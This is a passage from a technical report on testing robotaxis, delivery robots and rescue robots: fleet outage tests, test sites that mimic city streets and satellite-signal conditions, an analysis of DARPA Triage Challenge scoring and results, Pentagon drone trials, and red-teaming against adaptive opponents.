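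*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A waiting car still needs power for its sensors and computers, and a remote assistant cannot get it moving once the battery is flat.

### What a fleet-scale outage test would have to include

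A city is unlikely to let an operator block its junctions with 800 cars for a test. A more feasible test would put a dozen real cars on a closed course with the traffic lights switched off and simulate several hundred more. Both the real and simulated cars would send requests to the operator's remote assistants through its actual queueing software, because that is where the overload occurred in San Francisco. The simulated cars are needed because a dozen cars would send too few requests to overload the assistants.

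The outage would also have to last most of a day. In San Francisco, the surge in requests came about five hours after the first traffic lights went dark, so the system might have passed a four-hour exercise. A longer one would continue after dark and drain the batteries. Testers should cut power to the depot as well as the traffic lights, disrupt the phone network, and send retrieval crews through the same congestion as the cars.

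In some runs, nobody should answer the cars' requests for help, so that each car has to move out of the traffic lane by itself. In others, every link should work, but the control system should send a mistaken stop command to part of the fleet. The test should also cover the end of the outage, including the rush of cars reconnecting and the hours it takes to clear the backlog.

Firefighters and city dispatchers need to take part in testing, since they had to work around the stalled cars in December. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, proposed in a co-authored paper that authorities require robotaxi companies to join simulated emergencies.

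The testers should record the longest time that any car blocks a lane, and how long a firefighter's call takes to reach someone who can move the car. An average waiting time would be a bad measure. In San Francisco, more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on, yet an ambulance was still delayed by 40 minutes. The testers should also keep the date of the exercise from the operator, which could otherwise schedule extra assistants for that day.

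## Building a test site that behaves like a city

Most test tracks are on open, flat land, where a navigation receiver picks up every satellite in view and a camera can see an approaching car from hundreds of metres away. City streets lack both advantages. A test site can imitate many of the features that cause this without copying a whole city. The table breaks urban complexity into seven properties.

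| Property | What the system experiences | How a site can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked views | People and vehicles appear at short range | Parked vans, walls, dummies that emerge from behind them |
| Reflecting walls and glass | Satellite signals arrive late; lidar reports objects in the wrong place | Real buildings, or facades of different materials |
| Radio shadows | Satellite or phone signals vanish for seconds or minutes | Tunnels, shielded roofs, artificial tree cover |
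| Crowded spectrum | Messages collide and data links slow down | Many real or emulated transmitters |
| Narrow passages | There is little room to steer around an obstacle | Alleys, barriers, tight corners |
| Unpredictable people | Road users break rules or change their minds | Actors, hired drivers, robotic dummies |
| Streets that channel smoke and fog | Dense patches drift beside clear air | Smoke machines between full-height buildings |

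Blocked views test a vehicle's caution more than its sensors. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 5 metres in front of a car. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 6.6 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, but only 3.3 metres from 20. A better lidar wouldn't prevent the collision at 30, because the van hides the pedestrian until the car is too close to stop, so the car has to slow down before it reaches the van.

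Glass can cause lidar errors in two ways. A laser pulse may pass through a shop window, so the lidar detects the shelves inside but not the window. Or the window may reflect the pulse, so a pedestrian across the street appears to be standing inside the shop.

Wind blowing along a street stretches smoke into a long, narrow plume. Wind blowing across the rooftops can make the air between the buildings circulate, which may keep one sidewalk in thick smoke while the other stays fairly clear. A robot then has to choose between two routes with very different visibility, a choice it never faces in an evenly filled fog chamber.

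### How a wall delays a satellite signal

Multipath occurs when a signal arrives by reflected as well as direct paths, and its size follows from simple geometry. If a receiver is 15 metres from a tall, flat wall and a satellite is 30° above the horizon on the opposite side, the signal reaches the antenna directly and again after passing it and reflecting off the wall.

To find the extra distance, imagine a mirror image of the receiver 15 metres behind the wall, and so 30 metres from the real one. The satellite is so far away that its rays are practically parallel. The reflected signal therefore travels further by the part of those 30 metres that lies along the ray:

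2 × 15 × cos 30° ≈ 26 metres

Light takes about 87 nanoseconds to cover that distance. With the satellite at 60°, the extra distance would be 15 metres.

If both the direct and reflected copies of the signal arrive, they overlap, and the receiver measures the timing of the combined signal. The direct copy is usually stronger because the wall absorbs or scatters some of the reflected copy, so the error is normally only a fraction of the 26 metres. The measured distance also varies between too long and too short as the robot moves, so averaging reduces the error.

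If a building blocks the direct signal, the receiver picks up only the reflection, and the distance it measures is too long by the full 26 metres. Averaging doesn't help, because the error always has the same sign. The reflection may also be clean and fairly strong, which makes it hard to recognise as a reflection.

An ordinary street can produce this situation. Suppose the delivery robot waits 5 metres from the buildings on the satellite's side, with its antenna 1 metre above the ground. A building on that side blocks the direct signal if it is taller than about 4 metres, but it blocks the signal travelling to the opposite wall only if it is taller than about 21 metres. That signal hits the opposite wall 9.7 metres up, so a building of three or four storeys there is tall enough to reflect it.

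*GLIO2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single bad measurement of this kind can introduce errors of tens of metres. Their positioning system combines satellite signals with lidar and inertial sensors, but it still had a typical error of 7.8 metres on a half-hour drive through Hong Kong's Whampoa district. Reprocessing the whole recording afterwards cut the error to 3 metres, but a robot needs to know its position during the trip.

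On a 5.7-kilometre bridge, every competing lidar-based method lost track of its position. Software that tracks position by matching lidar scans needs distinctive shapes, and a long straight bridge full of moving traffic has few. A test site therefore needs some monotonous stretches as well as streets lined with buildings.

### innovITS Advance, a city that only the receiver could detect

Britain's innovITS Advance circuit was an early attempt to give an open track the satellite reception of a city. The track stood in a green field with a clear view of the sky. In a 2013 account, Dumville, Roberts and colleagues, in *On the Road under Real-Time Signal Denial*, describe how a device called Skyclone altered the signals inside the moving test car:

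1. An engineer assigns a type of district, from parkland to high-rise, to each of 14 zones on and around the track, and adds tunnels or jammers.
2. As the car drives, a precise reference receiver measures its true position to about 10 centimetres.
3. Software works out which satellites the imaginary buildings would hide from that spot. It removes their signals and weakens or delays the others.
4. The altered signals reach the car's navigation unit through a cable, or from an antenna inside a shielded hood on the roof.

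Jamming can be tested without transmitting interference outdoors, because no signal has to leave the car. A monitor at the site checks for leaked signals, and the operators shut the system down if it detects any.

The team tested the device with a commercial receiver in three scenarios. The recorded track became visibly noisy with imaginary city blocks inside the circuit and high-rises around it. In an imaginary tunnel, the receiver had no signal but kept reporting predicted positions. In the jamming scenario, a weak jammer reduced signal strength without stopping the receiver, while a strong one cut off the signal. The receiver's positions wavered after the signal returned, as the team had also seen in real jamming trials.

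Because the car was moving, its inertial sensors agreed with the altered signals, unlike in a laboratory test where signals are fed in by cable. But the companies behind the track and the device wrote the account, and it gives no position errors in metres to compare with those from a real street.

The simulated buildings also affected only the satellite receiver. Cameras and lidar still recorded a field, so a car that corrects its position by matching walls to a map could not have done so. The simulated jammers were crude as well. Their effect decreased linearly from the centre to a fixed edge, while real interference fades more gradually and buildings block some of it.

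A detailed model of real buildings makes the simulated reflections more specific to a site. In *An Open-Source Mixed-Reality Simulation Environment for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Cybersecurity*, Yang, Pant and colleagues (2023) traced satellite signals through a 3D model of Purdue University's campus and plotted the resulting position errors as a heat map. A drone developer could use such a map to choose which corners to test with a real receiver.

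### Four current sites

Physical buildings affect every sensor at once. The four sites below all have physical buildings but differ widely in size and in what testers may do with radio signals.

| Site | Size | Buildings | Artificial weather | Loss of radio signals | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity, Michigan | 13 hectares | Facades up to two storeys | None advertised | Tunnel that blocks satellite and wireless signals | Approved test groups |
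| K-City, South Korea | 32 hectares | City-like streets and alleys | Rain and fog | Facility that blocks GPS | Vehicle developers |
| ZalaZONE, Hungary | 15-hectare city zone on a 250-hectare site | 600 metres of facades, up to 10 metres high | Mobile watering system | Private phone network with simulated failures | Commercial customers |
| Muscatatuck, Indiana | About 400 hectares | More than 300 real buildings | None advertised | GPS and communication denial | Armed forces, agencies, companies |

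#### Mcity

The University of Michigan's Mcity test site resembles a small town, with junctions, a roundabout and a short motorway. Researchers can move its building facades to test how different materials and shapes affect sensors (Mcity, 2017). A later site map also shows an artificial tree canopy that weakens signals and a metal bridge deck that is difficult for radar (Mcity, 2022).

Testers can control traffic lights, rail crossings and pedestrian signals from any internet-connected device, and save a sequence to repeat it exactly for the next car. A low robotic platform carries a child-sized figure into the road when the test car reaches a chosen point. Mcity also has a system that lets a real car interact with virtual ones. This makes traffic easy to add, but a virtual car presumably reaches the test vehicle as data, so the system doesn't test whether the cameras would have detected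 that car.

The rules limit what a test can include. Companies need a signed agreement and insurance, and the speed limit in the urban area is 25 miles (40 kilometres) per hour. Drivers must obey Michigan's traffic laws, so a human driver may not run a red light to surprise the test car. Users must also bring a mobile phone for emergencies, which would complicate any test that takes down the phone network.

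#### K-City

K-City opened in 2018 in Hwaseong, about 40 kilometres from Seoul. It originally had urban, suburban, motorway, community road and parking environments, according to 이, 조 and 윤 (2022), two of whom worked at the institute that runs the site. By 2022, the operators had added artificial rain and fog, and a "communication shadow" facility that blocks GPS (The Asia Business Daily, *Completion of the Third Phase of K-City Advancement*).

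A third phase, finished in late 2025, added ramps, alleys, and bus and bicycle lanes. Testers can now make pedestrians or two-wheelers appear suddenly from blind spots, according to The Asia Business Daily. A vehicle cybersecurity centre opened alongside it, which can evaluate the security of complete vehicles, according to the government portal Smart City Korea (2025).

K-City comes closest of the four sites to offering fog and signal loss within one town. It isn't clear from public descriptions whether a car can encounter both at the same junction, or how thick and even the fog is. A developer would need a visibility reading to compare a result there with one from a fog chamber.

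#### ZalaZONE

ZalaZONE's city zone has 5 kilometres of streets, including a 400-metre main street with three lanes in each direction. The site's private phone network can simulate poor reception and outages, according to AVL, the engineering company that operates it. Testers can therefore cut a car's data link without affecting its satellite reception, which isn't possible in Mcity's tunnel.

The site has no established method yet for testing interference with satellite navigation. ESA's *GNSS Signal Integrity and Cyber Security Testbed for Autonomous Mobility* describes a two-year project, begun in November 2024, to design jamming and spoofing tests for it.

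Customers mostly want something simpler. The operator AVL ZalaZONE reported in a talk to a Hungarian insurance conference, *Current developments and domestic implications of self-driving vehicle technology* (2025), that driver-assistance systems dominate and that work on higher levels of automation has lower priority for now. Customers typically ask for standard scenarios from safety ratings and regulations, and projects using radio links between vehicles and roadside equipment are rare. A site that depends on paying customers has little reason to build taller facades or buy a fog system if few customers would use them.

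#### Muscatatuck

The Indiana National Guard manages Muscatatuck, a military training town. Its buildings are mostly brick and mortar, and it has nearly 3 kilometres of tunnels, 14 kilometres of roads, artificial rubble and a flooded hamlet. Rescue-training sites such as Disaster City and Guardian Centers have some of these features. Muscatatuck Urban Training Center's archived page *Muscatatuck Venues* lists 60 multi-storey buildings and calls one district an "urban canyon". John Nix, a retired Army officer, told Federal News Network that many other urban training centres are "not much more than cinder blocks and roofs".

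Muscatatuck Training Center can add role-players and animals to an exercise, and it has the broadest radio permissions of the four sites. According to the center's *Developmental Testing Platform*, its closed phone network can imitate many masts and several competing providers, and the site is cleared for specific kinds of ground-based electronic attack. The document listing these is classified, so a civilian developer can't tell from public information which kinds of interference a test could include.

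Permissions matter because the law treats jamming satellite signals differently from blocking them. A metal roof transmits nothing, so Mcity and K-City can use one to block satellite signals without disturbing anyone outside. But a roof can't send false signals to a receiver, so developers need a laboratory or a licensed interference range to test those.

### What a realistic site needs

*Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Webster, Smith and colleagues, 2024) surveys 30 American test sites for the US Army's engineers, who wanted to build their own. It concludes that a site should recreate real-world scenarios, offer flexible space and have technology for collecting data and connecting vehicles. Its list of obstacles for sensors includes some that a designer might forget, such as graffiti on road signs, glare and changing light.

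Older proving grounds, built to test brakes and suspension, tend to have high-speed tracks, steep hills and rough roads but may lack room for a town. Sites built for automated vehicles usually have flat streets and good data networks. A mild climate makes testing easier but, according to the report, can give developers "a false sense of progress".

Several companies found cheap substitutes for a city. At Castle, a former air base in California, Waymo used old dormitories as an urban street, and employees drove cars, rode bicycles and played pedestrians. Uber built its town on the site of a Pittsburgh steel mill, with shipping containers as buildings and deliberately erratic drivers. Containers block a view as well as brick does, but steel reflects radio waves more strongly, so multipath might be worse there than on a street of terraced houses.

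Webster and colleagues' most useful recommendation is that the Army define a vehicle's mission first, then the abilities the mission requires, and only then the test-site features to build. For the delivery robot, this might give a cluttered sidewalk and a doorway that blocks phone signals priority over a motorway loop.

The survey also shows that signal denial is hard to include. The Army's proposed location, Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, would probably not allow testers to deliberately block vehicles' signals. The report therefore recommends additional infrastructure to isolate the vehicles, so that jamming and hacking tests don't interfere with nearby military systems.

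Webster and colleagues used public sources to catalogue the features of test sites. They did not measure which features reveal failures, or whether vehicles that do well on a particular track later do well in traffic. A feature that 25 of the 30 sites share may therefore be essential or just easy to build.

### Which properties sites reproduce well

Test sites reproduce road layouts, traffic lights and blocked views well. A van hides a pedestrian the same way on a test track as on a street, and a robotic dummy can step out at the same moment in every run. A tunnel also makes it easy to stage a complete loss of signal.

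The height of city buildings is much harder to reproduce. A two-storey, 7-metre facade 15 metres from the delivery robot blocks only satellites less than 22° above the horizon, many of which contribute little anyway because receivers often exclude the lowest ones. ZalaZONE's 10-metre maximum raises the angle to 31°, whereas a 40-metre building would raise it to 69°.

Testers can partly compensate by moving the robot closer to the facade. At 3 metres from a 10-metre facade, it loses satellites up to 72° above the horizon, much as it would beside a tower. But moving closer also shortens the extra distance that reflected signals travel. For a satellite at 30° on the opposite side, that distance drops from 26 metres to about 5, so the site blocks satellites as the tower would but doesn't reproduce the large errors that the tower's reflections cause.

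Crowds are difficult to reproduce because real pedestrians react to the car. They hesitate, step back, or walk in front of it because they expect it to stop. A dummy on a platform follows its path whatever the car does, which suits a test of emergency braking. Actors can react as pedestrians do, but they know they are in a test, and few projects can hire several hundred of them. A robot could pass every test with single pedestrians and still get stuck in the crowd at a stadium exit.

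Most test sites have far less radio traffic than a busy street. Connected cars typically broadcast their position up to ten times a second, so 300 cars on a street could send up to 3,000 messages a second, compared with at most 120 from a dozen cars on a test track. A fenced site also has few neighbours, so it lacks most of the traffic that phones and wireless networks in nearby flats add in a city. Engineers can emulate extra transmitters, but they have to decide what mix to imitate.

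None of the four sites advertises a way to reproduce smoke moving along a street. Muscatatuck has suitable buildings, but testers would have to bring smoke machines and measure visibility at many points, because the wind would change how the smoke spreads from one run to the next.

### What public streets add and take away

A public street already has tall buildings, crowds and radio traffic, along with things no designer would think to include. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could cover all 5 kilometres of ZalaZONE's city streets in 10 minutes, so after a day of testing the car's developers know every corner. They may then tune the software to that site without noticing. Movable facades and signs help only if someone changes them without telling the developers.

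Testers lose most of their control on a public street. They can't jam signals there or fill the street with smoke, and they can't hold natural fog steady. People on the sidewalk have not agreed to take part. A safety driver can intervene to protect them, but doing so ends the run just before its outcome becomes clear.

Measuring the result is harder too. On the open innovITS track, a satellite reference receiver could supply ground truth to within 10 centimetres. Between tall buildings, the same blocked and reflected signals degrade both the reference receiver and the receiver under test. Testers therefore have to survey landmarks in advance or add expensive instruments, especially on the streets with the worst reception.

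Some test sites fall between a closed course and an ordinary street. Curiosity Lab, in a technology park near Atlanta, has a 1.5-mile (2.4-kilometre) test route where people live and work. Virginia's Smart Roads connect directly to public roads, so a vehicle can leave the closed course without interrupting the test. Slides from the Council of Europe (2021) show limited trials on public roads in the town of Zalaegerszeg as the next layer of testing after the ZalaZONE proving ground.

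Developers can also record satellite signals on a real street and replay them to a receiver later. The recording contains the real reflections and interference, and every new software version receives the same input. However, the recording matches only the route and speed of the original drive. If the new software brakes for a pedestrian where the old one did not, the car stops, but the receiver still calculates positions that move down the street.

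## Results of large trials in mock disasters and towns

Most test sites let engineers add one or two difficulties at a time, but a few large contests have tested complete machines in smoke, darkness and rubble, with limited radio links, all in the same run. The main recent example is the Triage Challenge, whose events were held from 2024 to 2026 by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Drones and ground robots searched mock crash sites and battlefields for casualties, represented by actors and manikins, and assessed who needed treatment first (triage). DARPA published detailed rules and some of the scores.

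### Earlier DARPA contests

*Korean team wins DARPA Robotic Challenge* (Tobe, 2015) traces DARPA's first disaster contest to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when no robots were immediately available to help. At the final in California in 2015, DARPA deliberately degraded communications between the robots and their operators, so a robot on a staircase had to keep its balance even if the next command didn't arrive. Twenty-four teams took part, and KAIST, from South Korea, won.

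The Subterranean Challenge ended in 2021 in a huge cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, with sections that imitated tunnels, caves and underground parts of a city. Fog obscured the robots' sensors, and a false wall moved. This is a good test of a robot that navigates by the map it has just built, because the map becomes wrong even though every sensor works. According to Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare*, the winning team's robot kept colliding with a wall, but the team still won the 2-million-dollar grand prize. A contest ranks machines against each other, so the winner may have a fault that would rule it out for regular work.

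DARPA's OFFSET programme, which finished the same year, tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns, with a target of up to 250 machines. Swarms are harder to score than single robots. A lost drone may not affect the result if another takes over its job, but a radio channel that works for ten machines may fail with 250.

### Conditions in the Triage Challenge

DARPA held the first event of the Triage Challenge in Perry, Georgia, in autumn 2024. The second took place a year later at Guardian Centers, a disaster-training site in the same town. Its two courses simulated a C-130 transport plane crash and a convoy ambush. *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, from the University of Maryland, describes the crash as a daytime scenario and the ambush as a night one.

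DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists the hazards for the 2025 event, which together could disturb every common type of sensor. Smoke, dust, fog and mist affect cameras and lidar. Hot spots can look like people to a thermal camera, and the sound of gunfire and explosions can drown out the groans and breathing that a microphone might pick up. Some casualties lay under a shallow layer of rubble, where only a rubble-penetrating sensor could detect them. Others walked around, so a robot could count the same person twice.

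Teams had to run their robots with full autonomy in 2025, so no one could steer a robot that had trouble in smoke. They also had to report each casualty's location, so an error in a robot's own position could spoil an otherwise correct assessment.

DARPA's list doesn't include how thick the smoke was, and outdoor smoke shifts with the wind, so two teams on the same course may have faced quite different conditions.

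### How DARPA scored the 2025 event

Teams earned points for each casualty they located and lost some for wrong assessments.

| What the team reported | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Breathing difficulty, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | +1 each | 0 |
| Wounds in four areas of the body | +1 each | −1 each |
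| Alertness of eyes, speech and movement | +2 each | −2 each |

A perfect first report earned 25 points. A team could earn 3 more for locating the casualty in the first five minutes, 5 more for an early assessment, and additional points for noticing later that the person's condition had changed.

Under this system, a robot that has found a casualty but can't see any injuries does better by guessing than by leaving the answers blank. Suppose that 30% of casualties are bleeding severely. A robot that always reports "absent" is right 70% of the time, so it earns an average of

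0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 points per casualty

without examining anyone. DARPA limited the benefit by requiring prize winners to pass minimum levels of accuracy, but the totals still mix what the robots detected with what they could safely assume.

### The 2025 results

DART, a team led by the research organisation Battelle, finished first with 728 points. It scored 536 on one course and 192 on the other, where three teams beat it.

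DARPA's leaderboard lists the C-130 course first and the ambush second, separately from the columns of scores. The table matches the scores to the courses in that order, which is the most likely reading but not certain.

| Team | C-130 crash (probable) | Night ambush (probable) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
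| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Robotika scored 36 points in total, and TTT scored none.

DART's scores don't show whether its robots worked well by day and poorly at night, because DARPA did not publish the number of casualties on each course or the highest possible score. If there were 30 casualties at the crash and 12 at the ambush (invented numbers), DART would have earned nearly as many points per casualty at the ambush (about 16) as at the crash (about 18).

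Four of the seven teams in the table scored more on the second course than on the first, so the other teams' scores give little reason to think that darkness made it harder for everyone. UAS-DTU came sixth on the first course and missed first place on the second by one point. Its robots may have suited the second course better, or one of them may have broken down on the first. With only one scored run per course, the totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

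Adding raw scores also gives more weight to the course where scores varied most. The seven teams ranged from 33 to 536 on the first course but only from 110 to 279 on the second, so the first largely decided the ranking. If each score were a percentage of the best score on its course, DART would still win, with 169 to RoboScout's 160, but its lead would shrink from 16% to 6%. UAS-DTU would also overtake PRONTO for fourth place.

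When DARPA (2025) announced the results, it praised Coordinated Robotics for detecting vital signs and injuries despite impaired visibility. The team won $300,000, the top prize for teams without DARPA funding. The published scores don't show how much the smoke reduced any team's performance, because there are no scores from the same course in clear air.

### How the finals separated the skills

For the 2026 finals, DARPA tested the main skills one at a time before testing them together. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describes four short courses, called gates:

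- At the first gate, robots searched for casualties for up to 15 minutes.
- At the second, they had five minutes to identify the most urgent cases. DARPA gave them the casualties' positions, so a poor search couldn't spoil the result.
- The third gate tested detailed assessment of injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation.
- At the fourth, robots measured heart rate to within 5 beats per minute and breathing rate to within 3 breaths per minute, without touching the casualty.

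This design restores some of the control lost in a realistic scenario. If a team does badly at the first gate but well at the second, its problem is with searching rather than recognising injuries.

The first gate's score depended on speed as well as accuracy. DARPA divided the run into *T* intervals of five seconds. If *C* is the number of casualties, *Lᵢ* the number found by interval *i*, and *Kᵢ* the number of false alarms by then, the score is

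100 × Σ(*Lᵢ* − 0.5 *Kᵢ*) / (*C* × *T*)

rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of zero. With 10 casualties, finding one after three minutes earns 8 points, because 12 of the 15 minutes remain. A false alarm at the same moment costs 4.

A robot that finds three of the 10 casualties after one minute, and no others, scores 28. A more cautious robot that finds all 10 after 12 minutes scores only 20. DARPA withheld the gate's prize from any team that found fewer than 60% of the casualties, but the faster robot still scores higher. For a rescue service, the better choice depends on how quickly the casualties would die and on whether anyone else is searching.

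### Working with medics

After the gates, the best four teams moved on to courses where robots worked with human medics. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, the difficulties on these courses included indoor areas, hidden casualties, low light, smoke and fire. The robots searched first, and the medics entered 10 minutes later, guided by a map on a phone or tablet. Once the medics were in, untreated casualties could get worse until they "died".

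The score out of 100 combined five results:

| Result | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties treated in time | 20% |
| Casualties located quickly | 25% |
| Urgent cases identified quickly | 25% |
| Correct priorities for evacuation | 15% |
| Correct choice of people for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

A team earned 15 extra points if its machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of the run. Treating three quarters of the severely injured casualties in time earned the same number of points.

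"Autonomous" also had a narrower meaning than in 2025. The software still had to find and assess casualties without help, but a team could drive the machines by hand for 10 minutes of a 25-minute run without losing the bonus. DARPA counted any time a team member spent in a no-go zone around the controls as manual driving.

### Signals, lights and safety rules

DARPA prohibited internet and cloud connections during runs, because disasters often cut them off. Teams had to do all processing on the machines or on their own computers nearby. At the gates and in the championship, people at the control station and those at the launch area could speak only over approved radios, and describing the course or its casualties would disqualify the run.

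Teams still had a working wireless network between their robots and the control station, so the finals tested the loss of outside services more than the loss of the control link. Buildings could still break that link. DARPA warned that a drone programmed to fly back to its launch point would probably crash if it lost contact indoors, and advised teams to make it land where it was. Because a drone that landed on the course could not take off again during that run, losing contact once could end its search.

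The finals combined smoke, darkness and restricted communications, but they didn't test what happens when satellite positions disappear or become false. DARPA required every active machine to report its GPS position at least once a second, and it used GPS coordinates to define the boundary that the machines must not cross. Jamming would have disabled part of the safety system while actors were on the ground and drones were overhead.

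Other safety rules made sensing harder. Drones weighing between 300 grams and 5 kilograms had to stay 6 metres from casualties, while ground robots could approach to 2 metres. In smoke with 10-metre visibility, a camera image keeps about 17% of its contrast at 6 metres and 55% at 2 metres, so the ground robot gets a much clearer view. Machines also could not use visible light to illuminate the course at night, so a team with only ordinary cameras would have struggled on the night runs even without smoke.

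### RoboScout's win at Disaster City

The finals took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground for rescue crews in College Station, Texas. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) reports 14 entrants. Herschbach (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reports that the scenarios included a military compound, a neighbourhood after a tornado and an attack on critical infrastructure.

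The university's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize with drones and four-legged robots. The robots carried colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. DART took second place and $500,000. The list of winners in DARPA's *triage challenge* gives teams and prizes but no scores, so it doesn't show how far ahead RoboScout finished. Herschbach mentions no failures.

DART had won three of the four gates, and RoboScout had won only the one for vital signs. One explanation is that RoboScout's machines and medics worked together better than DART's, even if DART was better at the separate skills. RoboScout's team had practised with working medics beforehand, and a partner company had built its interface for the medics. None of the gates required such an interface, although a confusing map can keep medics from using even perfect casualty reports.

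Chance could also explain the result. The two finalists each had one championship run, so a single stuck robot or a medic's wrong turn could have decided it.

The winner of DARPA's grand prize could have saved fewer simulated lives than the runner-up. DARPA says the prize goes to the team that saves the most lives, but timely treatment accounted for only 20 of the 100 points. For example, if one team's medics treated every severely injured casualty in time and the team earned half of the other 80 points, it would score 60. If another team's medics treated half as many in time but the team earned 65% of the other points, it would win with 62.

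The score also doesn't compare the medics' performance with how they would have done without robots. A hospital or fire service would want that comparison before buying any. Testers could get it by sending similar medics through equivalent courses with and without the robots, moving the casualties between runs so that the medics can't find them from memory.

### The Pentagon's drone trials

The first two rounds of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which began in December 2025, are hard to compare directly. Officials use the rankings to decide how many cheap drones to buy from each company. In the first round, a reported 24% of drones reached a target 10 kilometres away. In the second, all 11 platforms tested at long distance reportedly reached 15 kilometres.

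Some of this apparently rapid progress may be real, but the first figure is a share of drones and the second is a share of platforms, or drone models. If each model had four attempts and counted as successful when at least one reached the target, a 24% chance per attempt would become a 67% chance per model without any improvement in the drones.

The entrants and the course also changed between rounds. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes a first round with flights at four distances up to 10 kilometres, a target in an urban setting and an optional night mission. The second round had separate categories for long-distance flights and confined spaces, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Companies with weak long-range drones may have stayed out of the long-distance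 category.

The long-distance flights in the first round took place without jamming. It is unclear whether the organisers jammed any drones in the second round. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance category, said in a press release that its drones had been reliable under "heavily contested conditions". That might mean jamming, but the statement includes no details of any interference.

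A drone's score also depends on how it receives its commands. The near-perfect top score in the first round went to a drone controlled through an optical fibre that it unwinds as it flies. Radio jamming can't break that link, although the fibre may snag or snap. A radio-controlled drone could score just as well on a course without jamming but lose contact on a jammed one, so neither score is a good measure of the drone's autonomy.

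The results affect large purchases. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports plans to buy about 60,000 drones after the second round. Buyers who expect those drones to work under jamming need results from a course where organisers record the interference, as they do at the Norwegian jamming trials.

### The limits of contests as evidence

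DARPA excluded fire from the 2025 event. It allowed contained fire in the finals but ruled out uncontrolled fire, extreme temperatures and hazardous materials. These limits are sensible when actors are lying on the course, but they remove some of the main reasons for sending a robot instead of a person. A robot that can find someone in smoke may fail when the air is hot enough to damage its battery. High wind or heavy rain could delay a run, so the weather was probably milder than in many real disasters.

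Simulated injuries also have to be visible enough for actors to portray them and judges to score them. Under the finals rules, blood on at least four parts of the body counted as severe bleeding, even if none of it was flowing. This works for scoring, but a real casualty can bleed to death internally with little blood on the skin. Software trained on stage make-up may also learn features specific to the make-up. Stage blood is normally as cool as the surrounding air, while fresh blood is warm, so a thermal camera would record them differently.

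DARPA kept the exact layouts secret and varied the casualties, which stopped teams from memorising a course. But the teams knew the scoring formula, the types of injury and the timetable, and they could practise at a workshop each year. In the summer before the finals, RoboScout tried out its system at a rescue-training site in Virginia, where a medical simulation lab had staged a 13-vehicle pile-up with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs searched for 10 minutes before the medics entered, the same head start as in the finals.

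Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, attributes part of the team's success to its culture of field testing. Field testing improves a robot, and rescue crews rehearse too, but it also means that the finals test the team in a situation it expected. In a real accident, the medics might arrive before the robots, or no one there might know how to launch them.

The scoring could also hide unreliable machines. In the semi-finals, each team had two day runs and two night runs, and only the better score from each pair counted. A team that scored 90 and 10 by day would beat one that scored 70 twice, although most rescue services would prefer the second. At the gates, DARPA decided who qualified by averaging each team's first two runs, which better reflects the performance a user could normally expect.

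Results across several years are stronger evidence than any single run. DARPA (2024) placed DART first in the opening event, and the team came first again in 2025 and second in 2026. RoboScout rose from third to second to first. UAS-DTU, which had no DARPA funding, won a prize every year. A team would be unlikely to stay near the top through three events with different courses by luck alone, though the order among the best teams could easily change.

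The public record contains little about what went wrong. eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* lists overheating hardware and limited bandwidth among the teams' early problems but doesn't say how often they occurred. In a press release, Battelle says that DART "faced greater obstacles" in 2025 but doesn't connect them to DART's score of 192. TTT could have scored zero because its robots never started working, or because penalties cancelled out the points for everything they found.

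DARPA invites teams to discuss their lessons after each event, though they can withhold technical details. It also had reason to record serious failures in the finals, because hitting a casualty ended a run immediately and a machine that left the permitted area was out for the rest of the run. A rescue service could learn more about the danger to patients from a count of those events, with the conditions in which they happened, than from the final ranking.

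## Red-teaming against an opponent who adapts

A human opponent watches the robot and reacts to it, unlike the smoke on DARPA's courses, which drifted regardless of what the robots did. A robot that copes well with bad weather may therefore still be easy to defeat.

### How an opponent differs from bad weather

Suppose the delivery robot spends 10 seconds of a 10-minute trip crossing a road, and its data link drops out for 5 seconds at a random moment on each trip. The dropout overlaps the crossing on 2.5% of trips. If fog covers the street on 2% of trips, the robot meets fog and a dropout during the crossing about once in 2,000 trips. An opponent who can interrupt the link can produce this combination every time by waiting for a foggy day and cutting the link when the robot leaves the kerb.

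If *H*(*x*) is the harm that results from condition *x*, and *p*(*x*) is how often that condition occurs, the average harm from weather is

Σ *p*(*x*) *H*(*x*)

A very rare condition adds little to this sum. Against an opponent, the developer has to worry about the largest *H*(*x*) the opponent can bring about, however rarely *x* would occur by chance.

Opponents, unlike fog, also adapt to each defence. If a developer adds a check that rejects sudden jumps in position, an opponent stops causing jumps and looks for errors that the check lets through, so a check that worked at first may be useless within weeks.

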